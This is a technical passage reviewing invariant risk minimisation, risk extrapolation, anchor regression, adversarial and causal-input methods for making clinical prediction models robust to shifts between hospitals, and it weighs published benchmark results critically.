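A single pixel of an X-ray isn't a cause of anything, so selecting pixels would not work. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) instead learns a representation, Φ, which turns the raw image into a set of features. A final classifier, w, turns those features into a risk. Writing Rᵉ for the average prediction error in environment e, the objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

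Minimizing the sum alone would be pooled training. The constraint also requires the same classifier to be the best possible one at each hospital, given the features. If the features include the style of the image, the best classifier will use style at a hospital where it is associated with pneumonia and ignore it at a hospital where it isn't. No single classifier is then best at both, so the features have to leave style out. For the usual measures of error, the constraint means that patients with the same features have the same average outcome at every hospital.

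IRM has a weaker requirement than invariant causal prediction, which also needs the errors to have the same spread at every hospital. If a continuous outcome such as length of stay is simply more variable at one hospital, invariant causal prediction will reject even the true causes, while IRM can keep them.

The exact problem is too hard to solve for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues use an approximation called IRMv1:

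$$\min_{\Phi}\sum_e R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\left\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\right\|^2$$

Here Φ produces the final score, such as the log odds of disease, and w is a single number that multiplies it. The second term penalizes the model for each hospital where multiplying all the scores by a number other than 1 would reduce the error. This is close to requiring a calibration slope of 1 at every hospital. The modeller chooses λ, which sets how much the penalty counts.

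The main task was to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. The researchers flipped a quarter of the labels, so shape alone could give at most 75% accuracy. They coloured each image red or green, and colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
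|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Pooled training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The model trained on pooled data relied mostly on colour, which was the better predictor in both training environments. Colour's accuracy was 80% in one environment and 90% in the other, and IRM used this difference to reduce its reliance on colour. It did nearly as well as a model trained without colour.

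### Where invariant risk minimisation fails

The coloured digits contain one shortcut, and the researchers knew that it varied between the two environments. With more complicated data, IRM's guarantees need far more environments. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a linear representation that is invariant in training will be invariant everywhere if the training environments are diverse enough and number more than about

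$$d-r+\frac{d}{r}$$

where d is the number of inputs and r is the number of independent features that the representation keeps. With 100 inputs and 10 features, this is 100 hospitals. With 50 features it is 52. They found in their experiments that two environments were often enough, but they could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models, which include all the neural networks that hospitals might use on images.

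IRM can fail to remove shortcuts unless there are more environments than shortcut features, a result from Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski's *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) that Salaudeen and Koyejo describe in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022). Treating each hospital as one environment, data from three hospitals would protect against at most two shortcut features, but the covid-19 X-rays alone contained markers, arrows and differences in posture.

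The IRMv1 penalty can also fail to detect a relation that varies between hospitals. Suppose a model divides patients into two equally large groups and predicts a risk of 80% for one and 20% for the other. These predictions are right at the first hospital, but the true risks at the second are 70% and 10%. Multiplying the scores by slightly more than 1 would move the low predictions closer to the truth at the second hospital and the high ones further away. These effects cancel, so the penalty is zero at both hospitals although their true risks differ. Arjovsky and colleagues recognised that a linear classifier could let unstable predictors through, and left open whether the rest of the objective would eliminate them. The penalty also vanishes for a large network that fits its training data perfectly, whatever the network has learned, because it has practically no error at any hospital and no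 multiplier could improve it.

A model that is truly invariant across the training hospitals may still fail at a new one. Salaudeen and Koyejo prove that a representation can leave out some of the outcome's causes and still be invariant in training. For example, if three hospitals have patients of similar ages, a model that ignores age may be equally well calibrated at all three, but it will underestimate risk in a retirement town. Their method learns a second representation to capture the information the first one misses. They report average accuracy similar to that of other methods and better accuracy in the worst environment.

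In 2020 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four researchers who introduced IRM, compared many methods of this kind on image datasets. No method reliably beat well-tuned pooled training. Salaudeen and Koyejo add that pooled training was often the best method even in the worst environment, where invariance was supposed to help most. The comparison is now six years old and did not concern medicine, but it raised the standard for new methods, which since then have had to beat well-tuned pooled training, not just succeed on data with an artificial shortcut.

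### Equal errors and limited shifts

Risk extrapolation, which Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2021, replaces IRM's constraint with a simpler one. It adds a penalty for differences in the prediction error between environments:

$$\min_f\sum_e R^e(f)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}_e\big(R^e(f)\big)$$

A model that relies on a shortcut will usually have a smaller error in environments where the shortcut works well, so equalising the errors across environments discourages reliance on the shortcut. This requires at least two environments, and the unavoidable part of the error must be the same in all of them.

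That last condition is doubtful in medicine. The earlier prognostic model with three risk groups gave correct risks at both clinics, but its mean squared error is 0.178 at clinic A and 0.202 at clinic B. A model that gives every patient a risk of 30% has an error of 0.21 at both. With a large enough β, risk extrapolation would select this useless model because its errors are equal. The correct model would satisfy IRM's constraint.

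Anchor regression, introduced by Rothenhäusler and colleagues in 2021, doesn't look for a perfectly invariant relation. It is a linear method for continuous outcomes, and the environment serves as the "anchor". If r is a patient's prediction error and r̄ₑ is the mean error at that patient's hospital, the method minimises

$$E\big[(r-\bar r_e)^2\big]+\gamma\,E\big[\bar r_e^{\,2}\big]$$

The first term measures errors within hospitals, and the second measures errors shared by a whole hospital. With γ = 1, the two add up to the ordinary squared error, so the result is pooled training. A larger γ gives more weight to shared errors, such as predicting stays a day too short for everyone at one hospital. If the relations are linear and the environment only shifts the averages of the variables, the method minimizes the worst-case error for shifts up to √γ times as large as those in the training data,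 or three times as large when γ = 9.

The method assumes that the variables' effects on each other stay constant, but the hospitals' averages may differ, including the average outcome. It needs at least two environments and protects only against the kinds of shift that occur among them. If the training hospitals differ in age but not in blood pressure, a large γ gives no protection against a shift in blood pressure alone. The advantage over IRM is that the modeller can choose how much accuracy in familiar hospitals to give up for protection in unfamiliar ones.

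### Removing hospital identity

Another approach, adversarial training, removes information about the hospital from the representation used for prediction. One network turns the patient's data into a representation and predicts the outcome from it, while a second network predicts the hospital from the same representation. The first network is trained to predict the outcome well and to make the second one fail. If this succeeds completely, the representation has the same distribution at every hospital. The method needs data from at least two hospitals, but not outcomes from all of them, so training can include unlabelled records from a new hospital.

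Making the representation's distribution equal across hospitals is harmful when the patients really differ. In Zech and colleagues' X-rays, the pneumonia rate was 33 percentage points higher at Mount Sinai than at the NIH. If the representation had the same distribution at both, the model's average predicted risk would also be the same, so its errors in average risk at the two hospitals would add up to at least 33 points. A variant makes the distributions equal separately among patients with and without the disease, which allows the prevalence to differ. However, if one hospital's cases are more advanced, this variant would still remove real signs of severity.

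Sometimes the modeller knows the likely shortcut and has a record of it, such as the scanner model or whether the patient has a chest tube. In 2022, Makar and colleagues developed a method for such a nuisance variable, V. It learns a representation of the image that is independent of V, then predicts the disease from that representation. Data from one hospital can be enough, because the method uses the recorded nuisance instead of comparing hospitals. The method assumes that the association between disease and nuisance may change, but that the disease's prevalence, P(Y), and the way disease and nuisance together affect the image, P(X|Y,V), stay constant.

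| Method | What must stay constant | Environments needed |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant causal prediction | The distribution of the outcome given the chosen inputs | At least two, differing in every input's mechanism to find all causes |
| IRM | The average outcome given the learned features | At least two, often many more for a guarantee |
| Risk extrapolation | The size of the prediction error | At least two |
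| Anchor regression | The linear effects of variables on each other | At least two, differing in the ways that matter |
| Adversarial training | The distribution of the learned features | At least two, not all with outcomes |
| Nuisance variable | P(X\|Y,V) and P(Y) | One, with V recorded |

### Covariates that should stay in the model

Age and body mass index are often associated with the hospital, and they also affect both disease and test results. A modeller might be tempted to treat them as nuisances. Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024), in *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare*, extend the argument of *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness in Health* that this can be a mistake. Their example is a model that diagnoses a thickened heart muscle from an electrocardiogram (ECG). A high body mass index can cause the thickening and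 also changes the ECG. The graph is therefore:

- body mass index → thickened heart muscle
- body mass index → ECG
- thickened heart muscle → ECG

If body mass index (V) is distributed differently at another hospital, the selection variable in the causal diagram points to it. The path from the selection variable through body mass index to the disease (Y) stays open unless the model uses body mass index as an input alongside the other features (X), so P(Y|X,V) is stable and P(Y|X) generally isn't. Making the features independent of body mass index would not help, because the disease is more common among heavier patients.

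But adding V as an input can make the model less stable if V and the disease are associated only through a hidden common cause, as when a scanner is used mainly on a ward with many sick patients. A method such as Makar and colleagues' is then the better choice. Blaas and colleagues suggest checking whether P(Y|V) is the same in the old and new settings. For example, finding that the disease is equally common among 60-year-olds at both hospitals supports keeping age as an input. If the new hospital has no data yet, developers have to decide using medical knowledge.

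In their simulations, the benefit of keeping the covariate V varied widely. In one, a high test reading suggested disease in patients with V = 0 and health in patients with V = 1. A model trained where 40% of patients had V = 1 performed worse than random guessing where more than 80% had V = 1, unless it had V as an input. In another, the disease affected the test much more than V affected the disease, and leaving V out made almost no difference.

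Real ECGs resembled the second case. Blaas and colleagues trained a neural network to detect four groups of abnormalities in PTB-XL, a public dataset of 21,837 recordings from 18,885 patients. One version used only the ECG, and the other also used the patient's age. The researchers then drew test sets in which the share of patients over 74 rose in steps from 25% to 90%. As that share rose, most measures of performance fell for both versions. Including age helped slightly for heart attacks and conduction problems, but the gain was not consistent across the four groups. Including it did not lower the AUROC in the original or the shifted test sets.

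A separate model trained to predict age from the ECG explained only 64% of the variation in age, so the network could not have read everyone's age from the ECG. Blaas and colleagues think the disease's effect on the ECG was much stronger than age's effect on the disease, though the network may also have failed to learn how to use age. Because they created the shift by resampling patients by age, the rate of disease at each age stayed roughly the same. The experiment supports keeping age as a harmless precaution, but gives little evidence that doing so protects a model at another hospital, where more than age will differ.

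Abdelsamea and colleagues raise the same concern about medical imaging in general, warning that aggressive invariance constraints may suppress diagnostically important differences between demographic groups. They also say it is largely unverified whether deep networks trained this way recover causes or only correlations that happen to be stable.

### Intensive care records over a decade

In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) tested several of these methods on the intensive care records in MIMIC-IV, which come from one Boston hospital. They treated four periods as environments: 2008–2010, 2011–2013, 2014–2016 and 2017–2019. Four hours after admission, the models predicted four outcomes: death within a week, a stay of more than three further days, the start of invasive ventilation within a day, and sepsis within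 a week. Each period had between about 5,400 and 10,300 patients, depending on the outcome.

To measure how much performance fell over time, the researchers first trained neural networks on data from 2008–2010 and tested them on later periods. The largest fall in AUROC for any outcome was 0.090, for sepsis in 2017–2019 (95% confidence interval 0.080 to 0.101).

They then trained networks on all three periods up to 2016 and tested them on 2017–2019. They compared pooled training, IRM, adversarial training, two other ways of matching the features' distributions across periods, and a method that gives more weight to the period with the largest error. For some networks, they also used training data from 100 to 1,500 patients from 2017–2019, without their outcomes. For every combination, they trained 20 networks and calculated confidence intervals by resampling the test patients.

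None of the invariance methods made the models more robust overall. Some did significantly better than pooled training in particular comparisons and others significantly worse, but the differences were small. When the researchers used validation data to choose how strongly to enforce invariance, they mostly chose settings too weak to have much effect on training. Stronger settings didn't improve performance either.

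Guo and colleagues expressed the sepsis results as errors among 100 patients admitted in 2017–2019, of whom 11 develop sepsis. The models flag anyone with a predicted risk above 10%.

| Training data and method | Missed among 11 with sepsis | False alarms among 89 without |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010, pooled (expected from tests on 2008–2010) | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–2010, pooled (actual) | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016, pooled | 3 | 29 |
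| 2008–2016, adversarial, with 1,500 recent unlabelled patients | 3 | 28 |
| 2017–2019, pooled | 4 | 23 |

Adding data up to 2016 avoided two missed cases and three false alarms compared with the old model. Adding adversarial training avoided one more false alarm. Newer data therefore helped more than the invariance method. The fall of 0.090 in AUROC corresponds to one more missed case and seven more false alarms per 100 patients.

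This test is careful, with several outcomes and public code, but it covers only change over time at one hospital. Three periods are also few for methods that must learn what varies by comparing environments. If a new treatment arrived in 2017, comparing earlier periods could not have revealed its effect. Guo and colleagues cite two other studies in which invariance methods failed to beat pooled training on clinical data from different sources, so the problem isn't limited to change over time. They attribute the problem partly to looking for invariance without knowing what kind of shift to expect.

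### A positive result at a held-out hospital

Zhang and Li report the opposite in a March 2026 preprint, *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*. They combine adversarial training with a penalty similar to IRM's. For each hospital, they find the classifier that works best on the learned features, then penalise differences between these classifiers. They trained models on health records from three hospital systems and tested them on a fourth. The models predicted death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and acute deterioration within 48 hours.

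The comparison included ordinary training and two forms of pretraining, in which a network first learns from records without using the outcomes. The network learns to fill in hidden parts of a record in masked pretraining, and to give related records similar representations in contrastive pretraining. All the models had the same design and about 40 million parameters. Calibration error here is the average gap between predicted and observed risk.

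| Model | AUROC, training hospitals | AUROC, held-out hospital | Calibration error, held-out hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.865 | 0.819 | 0.055 |
| Masked pretraining | 0.861 | 0.812 | 0.061 |
| Contrastive pretraining | 0.858 | 0.806 | 0.066 |
| Practice-invariant training | 0.867 | 0.842 | 0.039 |

Compared with ordinary training, the new method raised the AUROC at the held-out hospital by 0.023 and lowered the calibration error by 29%. It also reduced the loss in AUROC between the training hospitals and the held-out one from 0.046 to 0.025. Both parts of the method seemed to contribute, since the AUROC was 0.831 without the adversarial part and 0.834 without the penalty. A simple classifier could identify the hospital from the features 72.1% of the time after ordinary training and 39.7% after the new method. Guessing among three equally large hospitals would be right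 33% of the time.

If these gains are real, they are large enough to matter, but the evidence is much weaker than that of Guo and colleagues. Zhang and Li don't name the hospital systems, and they report the results without patient numbers or confidence intervals. They held out only one hospital, so the results can't show how much the gain varies between hospitals. Training on each group of three hospitals and testing on the fourth would have given four comparisons from the same data. The baselines also don't include an established invariance method, such as IRM or standard adversarial training, and the tables don't report the three tasks separately.

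The theory behind the method is also questionable for these outcomes. Zhang and Li assume that local practice affects what the records contain but not what happens to the patient. The pneumonia patients with asthma are a counterexample, because the hospital's admission policy changed their risk of death. Readmission also depends on when a hospital sends patients home. Zhang and Li also say their training makes the features independent of the hospital among patients with the same outcome, but the formula favors independence among all patients. As with the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH, this can distort the predicted risks when outcome rates differ between hospitals. The better calibration at the held-out hospital suggests this did little harm here, perhaps because the rates were similar.

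### Pretraining as an alternative

A modeller could also forgo invariance methods and start from a large model pretrained on varied data. A model trained on records from many hospitals might be less likely to rely on patterns specific to one. Guo and colleagues mention models outside medicine that such pretraining made both more accurate and more robust to several kinds of shift, and they recommend trying it on clinical data.

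Pretraining did not help in Zhang and Li's comparison. At the new hospital, AUROC fell by 0.049 with masked pretraining and 0.052 with contrastive pretraining, slightly more than the 0.046 drop with ordinary training. They argue that a network has to learn local habits to fill in missing parts of a record. If one hospital measures lactate every morning and another only in emergencies, predicting a hidden lactate result requires knowing which hospital the patient is in. Consistent with this, a classifier identified the hospital from the features 78.4% of the time after masked pretraining, compared with 72.1% after ordinary training.

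This is weak evidence against pretrained models in general, because the networks were small by current standards and the three baselines differed by at most 0.013 in AUROC at a single hospital. The explanation also suggests that the source of the pretraining data may matter as much as the amount. A network pretrained on records from only three hospitals can learn the practices of each, but one pretrained on records from hundreds may have to learn what their patients have in common. Testing this would require pretraining the same network on records from different numbers of hospitals, holding the total number of patients constant, and measuring the loss at hospitals that contributed no data.

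## Whether causal and stable models predict better in new settings

The tests of invariance methods on hospital records gave mixed results. The main theoretical reason to expect a gain is a theorem about worst-case error, which needs four premises:

1. The mechanism that produces the outcome is the same in every environment.
2. The records contain all the direct causes of the outcome.
3. Shifts act only on the inputs.
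4. These shifts may be arbitrarily large.

If all four hold, the right predictor built on the direct causes has the lowest worst-case error of any predictor. The technical term for this is minimax optimal. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, write it as

$$\theta_{\text{causal}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\ E_Q\big[\ell(Y,f_\theta(X))\big]$$

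Here 𝒬 is the set of environments that can result from setting the inputs to any values, and ℓ measures the prediction error. The formula finds the largest average error in 𝒬 for each predictor f, then selects the predictor for which this is smallest. A predictor that relies on anything besides the causes will do badly somewhere in 𝒬, because the set includes environments where the link between that other input and the outcome is missing or reversed.

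The first premise, that the outcome's mechanism stays the same, is easy to overlook. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) uses a version of the theorem to support models built on direct causes, and states it for the set of all possible distributions. This can only mean all distributions with the same outcome mechanism. If patients with the same inputs died twice as often at another hospital, a model built on direct causes would be wrong there too.

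### What a worst-case guarantee leaves out

Suppose 40% of patients with a certain risk factor have a disease, at every hospital. One model uses only the risk factor and predicts a 40% risk for all these patients. A second model also uses whether a doctor has ordered a particular blood test. At the training hospital, doctors order the test for 80% of these patients who have the disease and 20% of those who don't, so the second model predicts a 73% risk for patients with a test order and 14% for those without. The table gives each model's mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for disease, 0 for no disease).

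| Share of patients tested | Risk factor only | Risk factor and test order |
|---|---|---|
| 80% with the disease, 20% without (training hospital) | 0.240 | 0.156 |
| 50% of both groups | 0.240 | 0.327 |
| 20% with the disease, 80% without | 0.240 | 0.497 |

The last row could describe a hospital where doctors treat obvious cases at once and test only doubtful ones. The first model is better by the theorem's criterion because its worst error is 0.240 and the other model's is at least 0.497.

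This doesn't make the first model better on average. If nine hospitals in ten are like the training hospital and one is like the hospital in the last row, the second model's average error is 0.190, which is lower than the first model's. The first model would have the lower average error only if more than about a quarter of hospitals had the reversed pattern. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a low worst-case error, and the first model gives all of these patients the same prediction.

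### The trade-off in linear models and bicycle rentals

In *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, Subbaswamy and colleagues proved that, for linear models with normally distributed variables, a stable predictor has the same mean squared error in every environment the graph allows. They compared it with the best possible predictor for each environment, which uses the strength of the unstable arrow there. The two perform equally well when that strength is zero. As the arrow gets stronger, the unstable association becomes more informative, and the best possible error falls towards zero while the stable predictor's error stays the same.

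The constant error is specific to that setting. When the outcome is yes or no, even a model that predicts the correct risk everywhere can have a different error at each hospital, as the earlier model with three risk groups did.

An ordinary model isn't given the local strength of the arrow. In the researchers' simulated example, the strength was 5 in training, and the ordinary model predicted better than the stable one across a range of strengths around 5. Outside that range, its error grew quickly. The researchers then drew 1,000 environments from each of a series of increasingly wide normal distributions centred on 5. The ordinary model had the lower average error when the standard deviation was below 3.1, but its worst-case error was higher at every width.

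They also tried a compromise that starts from the stable model and adds unstable inputs back one at a time, as long as each addition lowers the expected error. Because this procedure is based only on expected error, its worst case was as poor as the ordinary model's until the standard deviation reached about 3.3.

For real data, they used the bicycle rental data mentioned earlier, which has 17,379 hourly records. They trained random forests on each season in turn and tested them on the other three. The ordinary model used all four weather measurements, while the stable one used only humidity and wind speed, which a data-driven method had selected as invariant. They measured error as the mean squared error on the square root of the number of rentals.

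| | Stable model | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Median error in the training season | 41 | 37 |
| Average error in new seasons | 58 | 51 |
| Range of errors in new seasons | 35 | 105 |

The ordinary model was better in a typical new season, but its errors varied three times as much as the stable model's. A company that sells a model to 50 hospitals might accept that variation because its results average out, but each hospital gets only its own result. The experiment probably overstates how well the stable model performs, because the method that selected its inputs used held-out data from all four seasons. Even so, the stable model's errors covered a range of 35, so the relation between weather and rentals wasn't fully constant, which is relevant to the first premise.

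### A comparison on 16 prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt tested whether models that predict an outcome from its causes do better in new environments. They used 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, most of them from the TableShift benchmark. They trained models on data from some of each dataset's environments and tested them on data from another.

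They sorted the inputs using published research and the advice of a medical practitioner. They classed an input as causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. The "arguably causal" group included all the causal inputs, along with those that might both affect the outcome and be affected by it, and those that plausibly but not certainly affect it. Anti-causal inputs are almost certainly effects of the outcome and unlikely to be causes of it. For diabetes, the causal inputs were sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity was arguably causal because it raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also increase weight. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal.

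The table shows how many inputs fell into each group in the tasks related to health.

| Task | All | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| High blood pressure | 18 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | none |
| Length of intensive care stay | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | none |
| Readmission to hospital | 46 | 42 | 5 | none |
| Sepsis | 40 | 39 | 5 | none |
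| Lead in children's blood | 7 | 6 | 5 | none |
| Use of health care | 218 | 129 | 20 | none |

Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison, including boosted trees, several kinds of neural network and, for tasks with at least two training environments, methods such as IRM and risk extrapolation. In all 16 tasks, models with all the inputs had the best accuracy in both the training environments and the new one, within the margin of error. Models with the arguably causal inputs came next, and those with only the causal inputs came last. In seven tasks, the models with only causal inputs did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone.

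In seven tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less in a new environment with all inputs than with causal inputs. Causal inputs had the smaller drop only for death in hospital, where the model predicted survival for everybody. These results give little support for accepting the lower accuracy of causal models in the hope of a smaller drop.

Most surprisingly, adding anti-causal inputs to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks that had them. Models using only the anti-causal inputs were useless even in the training environments, and in two of the tasks they predicted extremely badly in the new one.

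IRM, risk extrapolation and similar methods didn't help either. In the eight tasks with enough training environments, they never beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal inputs. Invariant causal prediction found any causes in only one of the six tasks where the researchers applied it.

To guard against mistakes in the sorting, Nastl and Hardt removed the causal inputs one at a time and also tried 500 random sets of inputs per task. Almost none of these sets did better than using all the inputs. The exception was in predicting whether a pupil would solve a maths problem, where accuracy at new schools improved when the model did not know which skill the problem tested. That skill is plainly a cause of the result. Nastl and Hardt do not explain this finding, but the skill's effect may differ between schools, which would violate the first premise. They point out that social scientists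 expect effects to differ between settings. For example, smaller classes improved results in Tennessee but did much less in California.

Accuracy is a crude measure for medicine because it counts only whether a yes-or-no prediction is right. When few patients have the outcome, a model that always predicts "no" scores well. The findings held when the researchers gave patients with and without the outcome equal weight. But neither form of accuracy measures calibration, so the study does not show whether causal inputs give more trustworthy risk estimates in a new environment.

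### Causal inputs are not the same as stable inputs

The study compared models that use only causes with models that use all inputs, but a stable set of inputs can also include effects. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, illustrate this with a skin cancer model with two causes and two symptoms as possible inputs. One symptom differs between populations with different skin tones. If the other doesn't, it forms a stable set with the two causes, and this set may predict much better than the causes alone. Restricting the inputs to causes would exclude that symptom without making the model more stable.

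Nastl and Hardt's test of random input sets only partly addresses this objection. The 25 inputs for diabetes can form more than 33 million sets, so 500 draws could easily miss a good stable one. The test also couldn't include predictors that combine inputs through a known graph, like those of the Graph Surgery Estimator.

Another objection concerns the second premise, that the records contain every cause. The causal inputs for death in hospital were age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight, which are clearly not all the causes of death in intensive care. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to this model, which unsurprisingly predicted worse than one with 7,491 inputs.

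A later study, *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025), shows the size of this effect. It used eight of the same datasets and the same groups of inputs, and it reports average accuracies for several methods, including these two.

| Method and environment | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, training environments | 81.2% | 84.8% | 85.2% |
| Boosted trees, new environment | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
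| Neural network, new environment | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |

For boosted trees in a new environment, adding the plausible causes to the undisputed ones gained 6.8 percentage points, and adding the remaining inputs, which probably aren't causes, gained only another 0.3. Adding those remaining inputs made the neural network slightly worse. So models limited to undisputed causes did worse mainly because they left out plausible ones. These figures are averages over five random settings per method, without tuning, so the small differences may be noise. The results are strong evidence against restricting a model to undisputed causes, but only weak evidence about whether a developer should remove a suspected shortcut.

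The fourth premise, that shifts may be arbitrarily large, probably didn't hold either. The diabetes task divided people by race, the blood pressure task by body mass index, and the hospital mortality task by type of insurance. Dividing one survey or one hospital's records this way changes the mix of patients, but it doesn't replace the scanners or reverse a rule for ordering tests. Nastl and Hardt observe that if environments differ only in how common each kind of patient is, the best classifier for one is the best for all, so it makes sense to use every input. In their simulations, causal inputs gave the best accuracy in new environments only when the shift was strong.

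How researchers choose a model's settings also matters. Nastl and Hardt kept the version of each method with the best accuracy in the training environments, which tends to favor models that use shortcuts. Salaudeen and Koyejo found that their invariance method worked better when they chose settings by a test of conditional independence instead of validation accuracy. The choice of settings can't explain why the models with causal inputs did worse, since changing the settings doesn't restore the inputs those models leave out.

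Nastl and Hardt say their results don't contradict the theory, but show that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like theirs. They put the burden of proof on those who recommend causal methods. They also name two cases where such methods might help, the pneumonia deaths and the Boston hospital's change of record system, and in both cases people can identify which mechanism changes.

### Shifts in hidden common causes

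Reddy and colleagues propose a reason why models that use all the inputs predict so well. If an unrecorded variable U affects both the inputs and the outcome, and is more common in some environments than in others, then P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) can all change together even though every mechanism stays the same. A model that uses only the recorded causes is then no longer stable, because the second premise fails. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) likewise finds that a shift in unrecorded causes can change how the recorded ones relate to the outcome. Butler and colleagues consider this kind of shift particularly important in healthcare.

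An input that isn't a cause can then help by standing in for the hidden cause. In a hypothetical example, 30% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers have a lung disease. The records don't include smoking, but they do show prescriptions for nicotine patches, which 70% of smokers and no non-smokers get. At the first hospital 200 of 1,000 patients smoke, and at the second 600 do. The table compares two models from the first hospital, one that uses no inputs and one that uses the prescription.

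| Patients with the disease per 1,000 | Predicted without the prescription | Predicted with the prescription | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Second hospital, same prescribing | 100 | 165 | 200 |
| Second hospital, no patches prescribed | 100 | 67 | 200 |

Nicotine patches don't cause the disease, but including them as an input removes about two-thirds of the prediction error when only the number of smokers changes. If the second hospital doesn't prescribe patches, including them makes the prediction worse than leaving them out. Whether to keep such an input therefore depends on whether the hidden cause, here smoking, is more likely to change than the prescribing habit.

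Reddy and colleagues' general argument uses mutual information, written I(A;B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let E be the environment, Φ the features a model derives from the inputs, and Ŷ its prediction. They show that

$$I(Y;\hat Y)=I(\Phi;Y\mid E)-I(\Phi;Y\mid\hat Y)+\tfrac12\big[I(\Phi;E)-I(\Phi;E\mid Y)\big]+\tfrac12\big[I(Y;E)-I(Y;E\mid\Phi)\big]$$

The first term is the information the features give about the outcome within each environment, and the second is the information the prediction does not use. The two brackets involve differences between environments and are always equal.

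When the inputs cause the outcome, Y is a collider between the inputs and U. Reddy and colleagues argue that conditioning on Y therefore strengthens the link between the features and the environment, so the first bracket can't be positive. They also argue that conditioning on the features blocks part of the link between the outcome and the environment, so the second bracket can't be negative. Both must then be zero. When the outcome causes the inputs, the signs reverse, but the result is the same. That leaves only the first two terms, and Reddy and colleagues conclude that a model should learn what predicts the outcome within each environment, even if this differs between environments.

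The step with the signs isn't valid in general, because an open path shows only that an association can exist, not which of two associations is larger. Suppose a hidden cause makes a finding and a disease each occur in 90% of patients at one hospital and 10% at another of the same size. Suppose also that the two are almost unrelated within each hospital, so the first term is close to zero. In the combined records, 82% of patients with the finding have the disease, compared with 18% of those without it, so the finding is quite informative about the disease. A pneumonia network could improve its predictions in the same way by recognising the hospital.

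To show that hidden common causes are widespread, Reddy and colleagues estimated all four kinds of change in eight datasets and found that all were above zero. For hospital readmission, the estimates were 0.07 for P(Y), 0.10 for P(X), 0.11 for P(X|Y) and 2.03 for P(Y|X). A yes-or-no outcome holds at most one bit of information, so the estimate of 2.03 can't be right. Changes in all four distributions could also come from a shift in the outcome's own mechanism together with a change in the patients, without any hidden common cause.

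The comparison of methods fits their view better. Averaged over the datasets, accuracy in new environments was 77.0% for boosted trees and 64.9% for IRM. *When Shifts Happen*, the slides for a 2026 conference talk, gives 80.9% for an ordinary neural network and 65.5% for IRM. Hidden common causes are a plausible reason for the gap, but poorly tuned penalties or mild shifts would also produce a gap.

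The advice to learn relations specific to each environment is also hard to follow at a hospital that has supplied no data. In one simulation, a model given summary statistics of each environment's inputs, such as their mean and spread, recovered the right direction of an effect that pooled training had reversed. In practice, this requires a sample of the new hospital's inputs, so the method is reactive.

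### Benchmarks without harmful shortcuts

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) found in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that pooled training also does well on image benchmarks. On many such benchmarks, the most accurate models in the training environments are also the most accurate in the new one. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line" and often take it as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare.

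Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, dispute that reading. A model that relies on a shortcut does better in training and worse where the shortcut reverses. If a benchmark contained such reversals, models that were more accurate in training should be less accurate in the new environment. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that the usual test data don't include the shifts that would harm such models. In the earlier blood test example, this would mean testing both models only at hospitals that order tests much as the training hospital does.

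An average can also hide such cases. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used benchmarks for groups of examples on which models with higher training accuracy do worse. They found such groups, and they report that some contain over half of the test set. A search through thousands of examples will always find some that the better models get wrong, so the result depends on whether the examples in each group have something in common. The researchers describe the groups as semantically coherent, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

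Invariance methods can clearly outperform pooled training when a shortcut reverses in the test data. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compared IRM with pooled training on text classification, across nine combinations of dataset and shortcut type. IRM scored 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points lower than pooled training on data like the training data, and 6.9 to 58.1 points higher when the shortcut reversed. The researchers created these shortcuts themselves, as with the coloured digits, so the gains don't show how often or how far shortcuts reverse in hospitals.

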